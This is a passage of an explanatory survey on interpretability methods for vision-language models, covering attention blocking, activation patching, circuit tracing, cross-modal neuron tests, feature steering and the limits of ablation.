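The steering results are better evidence because the steering score depends on content. Adding a "pizza" vector at the image tokens changed the descriptions less in later layers, which we would expect if the model takes less from those tokens there. But residual vectors usually grow longer with depth, so adding a vector of the same length changes them proportionally less. Replacing the image tokens at each layer with those from a different picture would avoid both this problem and the problem with zeros.

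### Blocking attention

Attention blocking, or attention knockout, stops information from passing directly between chosen tokens without erasing the tokens themselves. The researcher adds minus infinity to the attention score for each chosen pair, which makes its attention weight zero. The remaining weights increase proportionally so that the total is still 100%. If the last token gives 50% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 20% to itself, blocking the image raises the question's share to 60% and the token's own share to 40%.

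*What's in the Image?* (2024) applies this to whole image descriptions. When the generated words couldn't attend to the image tokens, they could get information about the picture only through the question. The model still achieved an F1 score of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures both completeness and correctness. When the question couldn't attend to the image instead, the model failed completely, even though the generated words still could. Unlike coherence scores, F1 measures content, so the 0.4 score is some evidence that text positions can carry a usable, though incomplete, description of the picture.

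*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) explains that blocking attention to the image leaves intact the image tokens, all other attention and everything computed before the block starts. If a question token takes in information about a dog at layer 10, blocking its access to the image from layer 15 onwards doesn't remove that information.

Image information can also reach the text mostly through a single token. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) examines models that handle both images and text and use a special token to mark the end of each image. In one model, blocking the text's access to this marker reduced the ImageNet score to 0.04 and two captioning scores to 0.01. Blocking access to the last image token instead left the same scores at 0.41, 0.39 and 0.46. Another model kept an ImageNet score of 0.45 without access to the marker, but fell to 0.05 without access to the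 image tokens. A feature found at the marker could therefore carry most of the image information that one model uses, but matter very little in another.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested an earlier suggestion that models might collect information about the whole image in the last row of image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, blocking attention from that row to the other image tokens hardly changed performance, which is some reason not to treat a feature in the bottom row of that model's image tokens as part of a summary.

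### Patching activations between runs

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Shanbhag and colleagues similarly replaced single image tokens with word vectors, but only before the first layer. Researchers can patch at any layer, using activations that the model itself produced at the same positions.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, took pairs of pictures that called for different answers to the same question. They copied the vectors at chosen tokens from one picture's run into the other's, and measured how far the answer moved:

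$$\text{Restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is the increase in the probability of the other picture's answer after patching, divided by the increase when the model is simply given the other picture. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 for a dog picture, 0.92 for a cat picture, and 0.74 for the dog picture after patching. The score is (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8.

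The researchers also copied all the text tokens except the last one, at every layer, and left the image tokens unchanged. The two groups then carried information about different pictures, and the model's answer showed which group had determined it. The table lists the results for Qwen3-VL-4B beside the changes in accuracy from blocking attention.

| Task and pictures | Answer follows the text tokens | Last token blocked from the image | Question blocked from the image |
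|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, simple shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming an object, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation between two objects, simple shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation between two objects, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Place of one object, simple shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Place of one object, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For relations, such as one object being to the left of another, the information starts in the image tokens and moves to the text tokens in the middle layers. After that, patching the image tokens has no effect. When the model names an object, patching the text tokens has no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens has an effect through most of the network. When the model locates a single object, the path the information takes depends on the pictures. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made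 the text tokens important for naming objects. So even one model on one task doesn't have a fixed layer at which information moves from the image tokens to the text tokens.

Blocking the last token's direct access to the image does not reduce the model's accuracy in naming objects, although patching indicates that the model normally uses this route. Salazar and colleagues also replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the text tokens from a run with the real picture. The model then named the object correctly in 100% of cases with simple shapes and 82% with photographs. The text tokens already contained the object's identity, and the model used them when the image was gone.

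This changes how we should read the LLaVA-Next ablation. Even if the descriptions had stayed accurate after layer 12, the model might normally have kept using its image tokens after that and switched to the text tokens only when the image tokens were removed. Salazar and colleagues report the same main patterns in LLaVA-1.5, a close relative. But the weaker effect of late steering favours Rajaram and colleagues' account, so the disagreement isn't settled.

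Patching can also miss evidence that the model uses. Suppose the image tokens add 6 to the score for "dog" and the text tokens add 3. Patching in the text tokens from a cat picture leaves "dog" with 6 and "cat" with 3. With only these two answers, the probability of "cat" is about 5%, so the restoration score is close to zero, although the text tokens supplied a third of the evidence. Measuring the change in scores instead of probabilities would give one third. "No effect at any layer" may therefore mean that the model uses the text tokens but the image tokens outweigh them.

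### Consequences for a feature's label

These experiments separate three facts about a feature that a single label often combines: the token where the feature fires, the input its information came from, and whether the model uses that information there.

If latent 1 from the toy example fires on the word "dog" after a photograph of a dog, researchers could swap in a photograph of a cat to test whether the activation depends on the picture. They could then block the word's position from accessing the image tokens, starting at the first layer, to test whether the information came directly from those tokens or through other words.

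A label can also be wrong at image tokens. A latent at layer 24 might fire on every dog patch and nothing else, and pass every stimulus test, even though the model no longer takes information from those patches at that layer. It could still be right to say that the latent "represents dogs", but calling it "the visual feature the model uses to recognise dogs" would require a patching result at that layer, for the same question and prompt format.

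### Following individual features through the network

Blocking and patching usually deal with whole groups of tokens. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, tried to follow individual features through the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. They replaced each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which learns to produce the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Each transcoder feature therefore has one direction that it responds to and another that it writes.

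For each prompt, they then computed an attribution graph, which links token embeddings, active features and possible next words. The strength of the link from source s to target t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the source's activation and w is how much the target's input rises for each unit of it. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and its link to a "Mars" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2.0. The contributions add up only because the method holds the attention pattern fixed at its values for that prompt. The graph can show that information moved from a patch to a word, but not why the model attended to that patch.

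People then named the features from their strongest examples and grouped similar features. For a picture of Mars, the resulting circuit begins with general visual features, including one for planets. These lead to more specific features and finally to a joint feature that combines the planet's appearance with the word "Mars" and contributes most to the output.

Yang and colleagues tested this by suppressing the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activating visual features they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the model's answer both changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the visual features contribute to the later concept, at least in the version of the model with transcoders, which they used for all their experiments. But they judged the results by inspection and give no success rate over many pairs of pictures.

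They place the first joint features at around layer 20, with mostly modality-specific features before that. But in their addition example, a picture of an unfinished sum activated features for numbers in the lower layers, and they suggest that simple concepts may converge earlier. The layer where image and text representations meet may well differ between concepts.

Some of the labels are open to doubt. The picture of Mars also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a visual association that doesn't depend on meaning. But a "space shuttle" feature might respond to a bright object against a dark sky. A photograph of a shuttle on a runway in daylight would test that. The link could also come from text, where Mars and spacecraft often appear together. Another feature fired on pictures of sea urchins, sea slugs and sea cucumbers, which look very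 different but all have "sea" in their names. This feature is visual in that pictures activate it, but language seems to determine which pictures do.

### A shared hub or separate streams

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models place inputs with similar meanings near each other in a shared space, whether they are English, Chinese, code, images or sound. They take the name from a theory that the human brain combines information from different senses in a central hub. In a model trained mostly on English, they expect English words to anchor the shared space.

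The basic test is whether a picture's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to that of an unrelated caption. For English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar vectors than mismatched pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. Similarly, the vector for "5+3" was closer to that for "two plus six", which has the same value, than to those for expressions with a different value.

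Wu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. This comparison is possible because the vocabulary contains both words. If a model's vocabulary contains only text, the logit lens can only return pieces of text for an image token, so finding an English word there doesn't show that the picture is closer to language than to other pictures. For such models, they therefore rely on the similarity test, and report that the pattern extends to images and audio.

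Each line of evidence answers a somewhat different question:

| Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whether matching inputs are closer than mismatched ones | They are, most clearly in the middle layers for translations |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Whether the adapter's outputs lie near fitting words | No more than random vectors do |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Whether a feature's image and text examples have matching descriptions | More often in later layers |
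| Rajaram and colleagues | Whether text directions steer image tokens | No better than random vectors |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether features combine visual and verbal concepts | Mostly from about layer 20 |

Suppose a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.20 to its own caption, 0.12 to an unrelated caption and 0.70 to a photograph of a car. It passes the hub test because 0.20 is more than 0.12. But it is much closer to the car photograph than to its own caption, so images and text lie in largely separate regions. Passing the hub test is also compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that matched concepts have different directions in images and text. To support a claim that the modalities share a space, researchers therefore need to measure similarity within each modality as well as between them.

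The findings on interventions are harder to reconcile. Wu and colleagues report that interventions in one type of data predictably change the output for another, but text directions failed on the image tokens of LLaVA-Next. Where the intervention was made could explain some of this difference. Adding a word's direction just before the answer can make that word more likely without changing how the model represents the picture, but adding it at the image tokens works only if the model carries it forward to later tokens.

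Rajaram and colleagues suggest that text-like features appear at image tokens only in later layers, when LLaVA-Next no longer uses those tokens for captions. If so, text directions should work better in a model that still uses its image tokens in late layers. Qwen3-VL-4B seems to do this when naming a single object, so steering its late image tokens with text directions would test the explanation. If that also failed, separate image and text directions would be a more likely explanation than late timing.

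## Testing whether the model uses a feature across modalities

A feature can fire on every example of a concept without affecting the model's answers. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE from scratch on LLaVA-MORE and picked ten latents strongly associated with questions about spatial relations. All ten fired on every example in a spatial test set, but removing any one of them changed accuracy on that test by at most 1.4 percentage points.

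An SAE learns whatever directions help it reconstruct the activations, including ones that later layers don't use. Some of these ten latents may also respond to something the examples share besides spatial relations, such as their yes-or-no format.

### The transfer test

To test for use across modalities, a researcher finds a feature in one modality and intervenes on it in the other. For a latent that seems to represent dogs, the steps would be:

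1. Find the latent using photographs only.
2. Ask text-only questions that require knowledge of dogs, such as which of four animals barks, and remove the latent while the model answers.
3. Remove random features that are equally active on the same tokens.
4. Repeat both removals on unrelated questions in the same format.
5. Run the test in reverse, finding the latent with text and removing it while the model answers questions about photographs.

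The random features need to be as active as the tested feature, because removing an inactive latent has no effect. The unrelated questions show whether removing a feature damages the model in general.

The numbers below are invented. They show how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when a researcher removes each feature. All three named features fire on photographs of dogs, and the shared and irrelevant ones also fire on the word "dog".

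| Feature removed | Dog photographs | Text about dogs | Car photographs | Text about cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 14 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Visual | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random, equally active (average) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Based on activation alone, both the shared feature and the irrelevant one would count as cross-modal. But only the shared feature causes a clearly larger loss on text about dogs than random features do (11 points compared with 1), and it causes no extra loss on text about cars.

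If the visual feature never fires on text, ablating it there removes nothing, so the result in text is less informative than it looks. The researcher can also steer with the feature while the model reads text. If this shifts the answers towards dogs, later layers can respond to that direction in text, though they may not normally rely on it. Anthropic ran a similar test across formats when it steered ASCII and SVG drawings with features found in prose, but all of the input was text.

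### Ranking neurons by contribution

Researchers can also select neurons by how much they add to a particular answer. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (June 2026) scores neuron i for an answer token t as

$$s_i = a_i\,(u_t \cdot w_i)$$

Here a_i is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, w_i is the direction it writes into the residual stream, and u_t is the vector the model uses to score token t. The product in brackets is how much each unit of activation adds directly to the token's score. With invented numbers for the answer "Canada":

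| Neuron | Activation | Added to "Canada" per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Feature P has the highest activation, but feature Q contributes the most. P may be very active because the prompt contains a picture or ends in a question mark, yet contribute almost nothing to this answer.

The contribution score can also mislead, because it counts only a neuron's direct effect on the answer. An early neuron that responds to rabbits and affects the answer through later neurons could score near zero, even if the model fails without it. The gradient score that Schwettmann and colleagues used on GPT-J includes these indirect effects.

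The score also favours neurons that help produce the first piece of the answer, whatever their meaning. In one failed case in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, the answer was that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The neuron chosen for the text question mainly promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker".

### The same fact through text and images

The paper uses this ranking to test whether a model retrieves a fact through the same neurons in both modalities. It prompts the model for each fact in three ways. For the singer Cher's original name, the text version names her without a picture, the image version shows a photograph and refers to her as "the person in the photo", and the combined version shows a photograph and names her.

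In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the 50 neurons that contributed most for text and the 50 that contributed most for images was only 0.018. For the top 1,000, it was 0.022. The overlap between the image and combined versions was about 0.93. The paper concludes that models keep knowledge about the same entity in separate, modality-specific pathways. The separation was weaker in Qwen-VL, where the text and image sets had an overlap of about 0.3.

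This comparison doesn't cleanly separate image from text, because the image version also contains a written question. Adding any picture might change which neurons contribute most. That would explain why naming Cher makes so little difference once there is a photograph, even though her name should be enough to answer the question. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. When InstructBLIP is asked where the Angora rabbit comes from, the same neuron contributes most in both picture conditions, and it promotes "hole", "golf" and "course".

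Pairing the written question about Cher with an unrelated photograph, such as one of a bench, would show how much adding any picture changes the neuron ranking. Comparing two wordings of the text-only question would give a baseline for the overlap. The overlap of 0.018 between modalities would be striking if the two wordings' top 50 neurons had an overlap of 0.9, but much less so if they had an overlap of 0.1.

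The paper then edits facts in the model. For each set of neurons, its method learns small changes to the outputs of 20 to 40 of them until the model gives a new answer. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer after the edit.

| Model and question | Text neurons edited | Image neurons edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, text only | 88.7% | 86.7% | 96.3% |
| InstructBLIP, with a picture | 60.7% | 84.0% | 91.7% |
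| LLaVA-1.5, text only | 65.9% | 63.9% | 94.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with a picture | 25.8% | 88.5% | 91.1% |

Editing both the image neurons and the text neurons works best, as the paper argues. But editing only the image neurons changed the answers to text-only questions almost as often as editing the text neurons did, which is hard to reconcile with separate pathways for images and text. The reverse effect was much weaker in LLaVA, where editing the text neurons produced the new answer on only 25.8% of questions with a picture.

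After ordinary fine-tuning, all three models gave the new answer at least 98% of the time on both kinds of question, but many of their unrelated answers also changed. The SERAC method transferred worst, scoring 99.6% with a picture and 28.1% without one in InstructBLIP. SERAC stores its edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when to apply them, so the classifier probably caused this failure, rather than the way the model stores knowledge.

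A successful edit shows that neurons chosen with pictures are active enough on text-only questions to produce a new answer. It doesn't show that those neurons stored the old fact, because training changes what they output. The paper compares several ways of choosing neurons by contribution, but editing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice matters at all.

### Emotion in speech and faces

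In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a transfer test similar to the one described above. They studied Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which all accept both sound and images. The models classified podcast speech and photographs of faces as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral.

The researchers measured how often each feed-forward neuron fired for each emotion. A neuron's score was the gap between its highest firing rate and its second highest. If a neuron fired on 40% of tokens for angry voices, 25% for fearful ones and less for the rest, it scored 0.15 for anger. They took the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, separately for speech and for faces, using only examples the model had answered correctly. They used different examples for testing.

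This selection largely avoids confusing modality with position because it compares angry faces with fearful faces, which occupy the same place in the prompt. A neuron that responds to early tokens regardless of their content would fire equally often for every emotion and score zero.

The researchers then set the selected neurons to zero. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the emotion the neurons were selected for, averaged over the five emotions.

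| Model | Faces, face neurons removed | Faces, speech neurons removed | Speech, speech neurons removed | Speech, face neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.8 | −18.1 | −14.9 | −8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −10.4 | −7.2 | −11.7 | −7.3 |

Removing neurons from the other modality had about half to four-fifths of the effect of removing neurons from the same modality. It changed average accuracy on the other four emotions by at most 1.1 points, as did removing random sets of the same size. Multiplying the activations of neurons from the other modality by 1.5 raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 1.8 to 6.9 points.

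The random sets of neurons matched the selected ones in size but not in activation, so they are a weak control. The other emotions are a better control, because removing the same neurons had little effect on them. General damage to the model therefore can't explain the results.

A shared step in choosing the answer could also explain these results. Suppose the "anger" neurons make the model more likely to answer "angry" whatever it sees or hears. Removing them would lower accuracy on angry faces and angry voices, and might slightly raise it on other emotions. The models answered with a letter and the options were in random order, so the neurons can't just promote one letter, but they could promote whichever option means anger. Zhao and colleagues accept that neurons in late layers may partly represent this decision. Counting how often the model says "angry" about faces that aren't angry would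 help separate a change in perception from a change in the tendency to give that answer.

A speech recording contains both words and a tone of voice, so a neuron selected with angry speech might respond to the words rather than the tone. Recordings of one neutral sentence spoken with different emotions would remove the difference in wording.

Findings from images and text seem to extend to audio in a limited way. These three models use some of the same neurons to classify emotion in faces and in voices, though the neurons selected in the two modalities overlap only slightly. But the models did poorly on the speech task, scoring between 27% and 37% when guessing would give 20%. Removing face neurons from MiniCPM-o-4.5 lowered its speech accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, or about 31 of 750 answers. Emotion may also be a special case, because both tasks offered the same five written options.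 Testing whether neurons for photographs of dogs affect the recognition of barking would be a useful next step.

### Steering the image encoder

In a LLaVA-type model, researchers can also change a feature before it reaches the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder and inserted it between the encoder and the rest of LLaVA-1.5. They then set one latent to a chosen value on every image token and left the language model unchanged.

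Researchers gave the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a "pencil" latent, the poem first picked up attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. For a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering a "knife" latent made the model first describe the knives as wooden utensils and then leave them out, while still mentioning the strawberries and the board.

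To measure the effect over many latents, the researchers asked the model for a one-word description and used CLIP to compare the word with the 16 images that most activate the latent. Fixing each of 1,000 latents at 100 on a white image raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of images and class names average 0.283, and random pairs average 0.185, so the rise is about half the size of the gap between them.

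These results support the claim that the language model can turn a visual feature into matching words. They don't show that the feature is cross-modal, because CLIP's image encoder never receives text and the researchers didn't intervene on text input. To support that stronger claim, they would need to find the corresponding direction inside the language model and test it on prompts without images.

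### Features changed by multimodal training

MMDiff, the main method of Batra and colleagues, extends the work on spatial features by Naghashyar and colleagues to more models, and to reading text in pictures and responding to harmful requests. It again looks for features whose direction changed when a text-only SAE was trained further on a multimodal model. To remove a feature with unit direction v, the researchers replace each activation y with

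$$y - (y \cdot v)\,v$$

If v is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The researchers make this change in every layer, but only at text tokens. The table gives PaliGemma 2's average accuracy changes in percentage points and shows why tests on unrelated tasks matter.

| Features removed | Spatial questions | General questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Chosen only for firing more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
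| Chosen by the full method | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing the second group of features hurts performance on spatial questions the most, but it hurts performance on general questions even more, so these features aren't specifically spatial. Only the features chosen by the full method have a large and selective effect. The random features came from the same layers, but the researchers didn't match them for activation. Removing features for reading text had a similarly selective effect, lowering scores by an average of 16.9 points on text-reading tasks and by at most 1.6 points on general questions.

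These ablations support the claim that the model uses certain directions at text tokens when it answers questions about pictures, but it is less clear whether the features are visual. Batra and colleagues kept the question fixed and replaced the picture with a plain grey one, a control missing from the earlier study. Activation fell by 36.8% for the text-reading features but by only 8.3% for the spatial ones. The researchers take this as confirmation that the features depend on the image, which is true to some extent, but the spatial features kept most of their activation without it. Setting each feature to its grey-picture value, instead of removing it, would show whether the part of its activation that depends on the picture affects the answer.

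Removing the ten best spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 points in the instruction-tuned version of PaliGemma 2 and about 3.2 points in the pretrained version. This suggests that instruction tuning made the features more important. The pretrained version had already learned from images, so the comparison doesn't show that learning from images created the features. The pretrained version may also have lost less accuracy because it was worse at the test questions to begin with.

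The steering results are weaker evidence about individual features. Adding one feature's direction raised spatial accuracy by an average of 2.6 points. A standard steering vector, which is the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, raised it by 9.0, and the full method, which combines both kinds of steering over several layers, raised it by 12.6. A transfer test would also include spatial questions with no picture, such as whether a cup on a table is above or below the table. If removing a feature lowered accuracy on those questions too, "shared spatial feature" would be a more accurate label than "visual feature."

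### Limits of ablation and steering

Steering can push activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. If a pencil latent never rises above 12 on real photographs, fixing it at 100 tests the model on activations it would never otherwise receive. Negative values are also unusual, since these latents are normally zero or positive. Pach and colleagues could instead set the knife latent to zero, its value when no knife is present.

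As a control, researchers should use only values that the feature takes on real examples and compare the result with that of random directions of the same length. They should also check that the output is still coherent. When Batra and colleagues removed features linked to harmful answers, a minority of the removals broke the model's output instead of making it refuse. Broken output also counts as a failed attack, so a lower rate of successful attacks doesn't by itself show that the model refused more often.

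Ablation has the opposite weakness, since a feature can look unimportant because of what other components do. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 5 in the model's scores, and two features each add 3 to that lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same and both features look unused. Removing both puts "cat" ahead by 1. Researchers should therefore measure the change in scores, as with patching, and also remove similar features together.

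Removing a feature may barely change the scores if a backup component becomes active only once the feature is gone. Researchers can test for this by removing the feature while holding all later components at their values from the normal run, so that none of them can compensate. Any change in the scores is then the feature's direct contribution.

MMDiff removes the direction in every layer, which prevents later layers from writing it again but doesn't stop a backup that uses a different direction. It also removes part of any other feature that partly shares that direction. For a feature with a cosine of 0.5 to the removed direction, this removes a quarter of its squared length. Removing the direction in just one layer, and removing random directions that overlap just as much with other active features, would show how much of the loss comes from this side effect.

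The result can also depend on which token positions researchers intervene on. MMDiff does not intervene on image tokens, so it could miss a feature that the model uses only there. In LLaVA-Next, directions taken from text did no better than random ones at image tokens, but the same directions might work at text tokens. To control for this, researchers can run the same intervention separately at the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token, then at all of them together.

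These runs also need to account for the number of tokens, because adding a direction to 576 image tokens is a much larger intervention than adding it to 20 question tokens. A researcher could compare the effects of adding it to the 20 question tokens, to the 20 image tokens where the feature is most active, and to 20 random image tokens. If only the most active image tokens have an effect, the number of altered tokens can't explain the difference.
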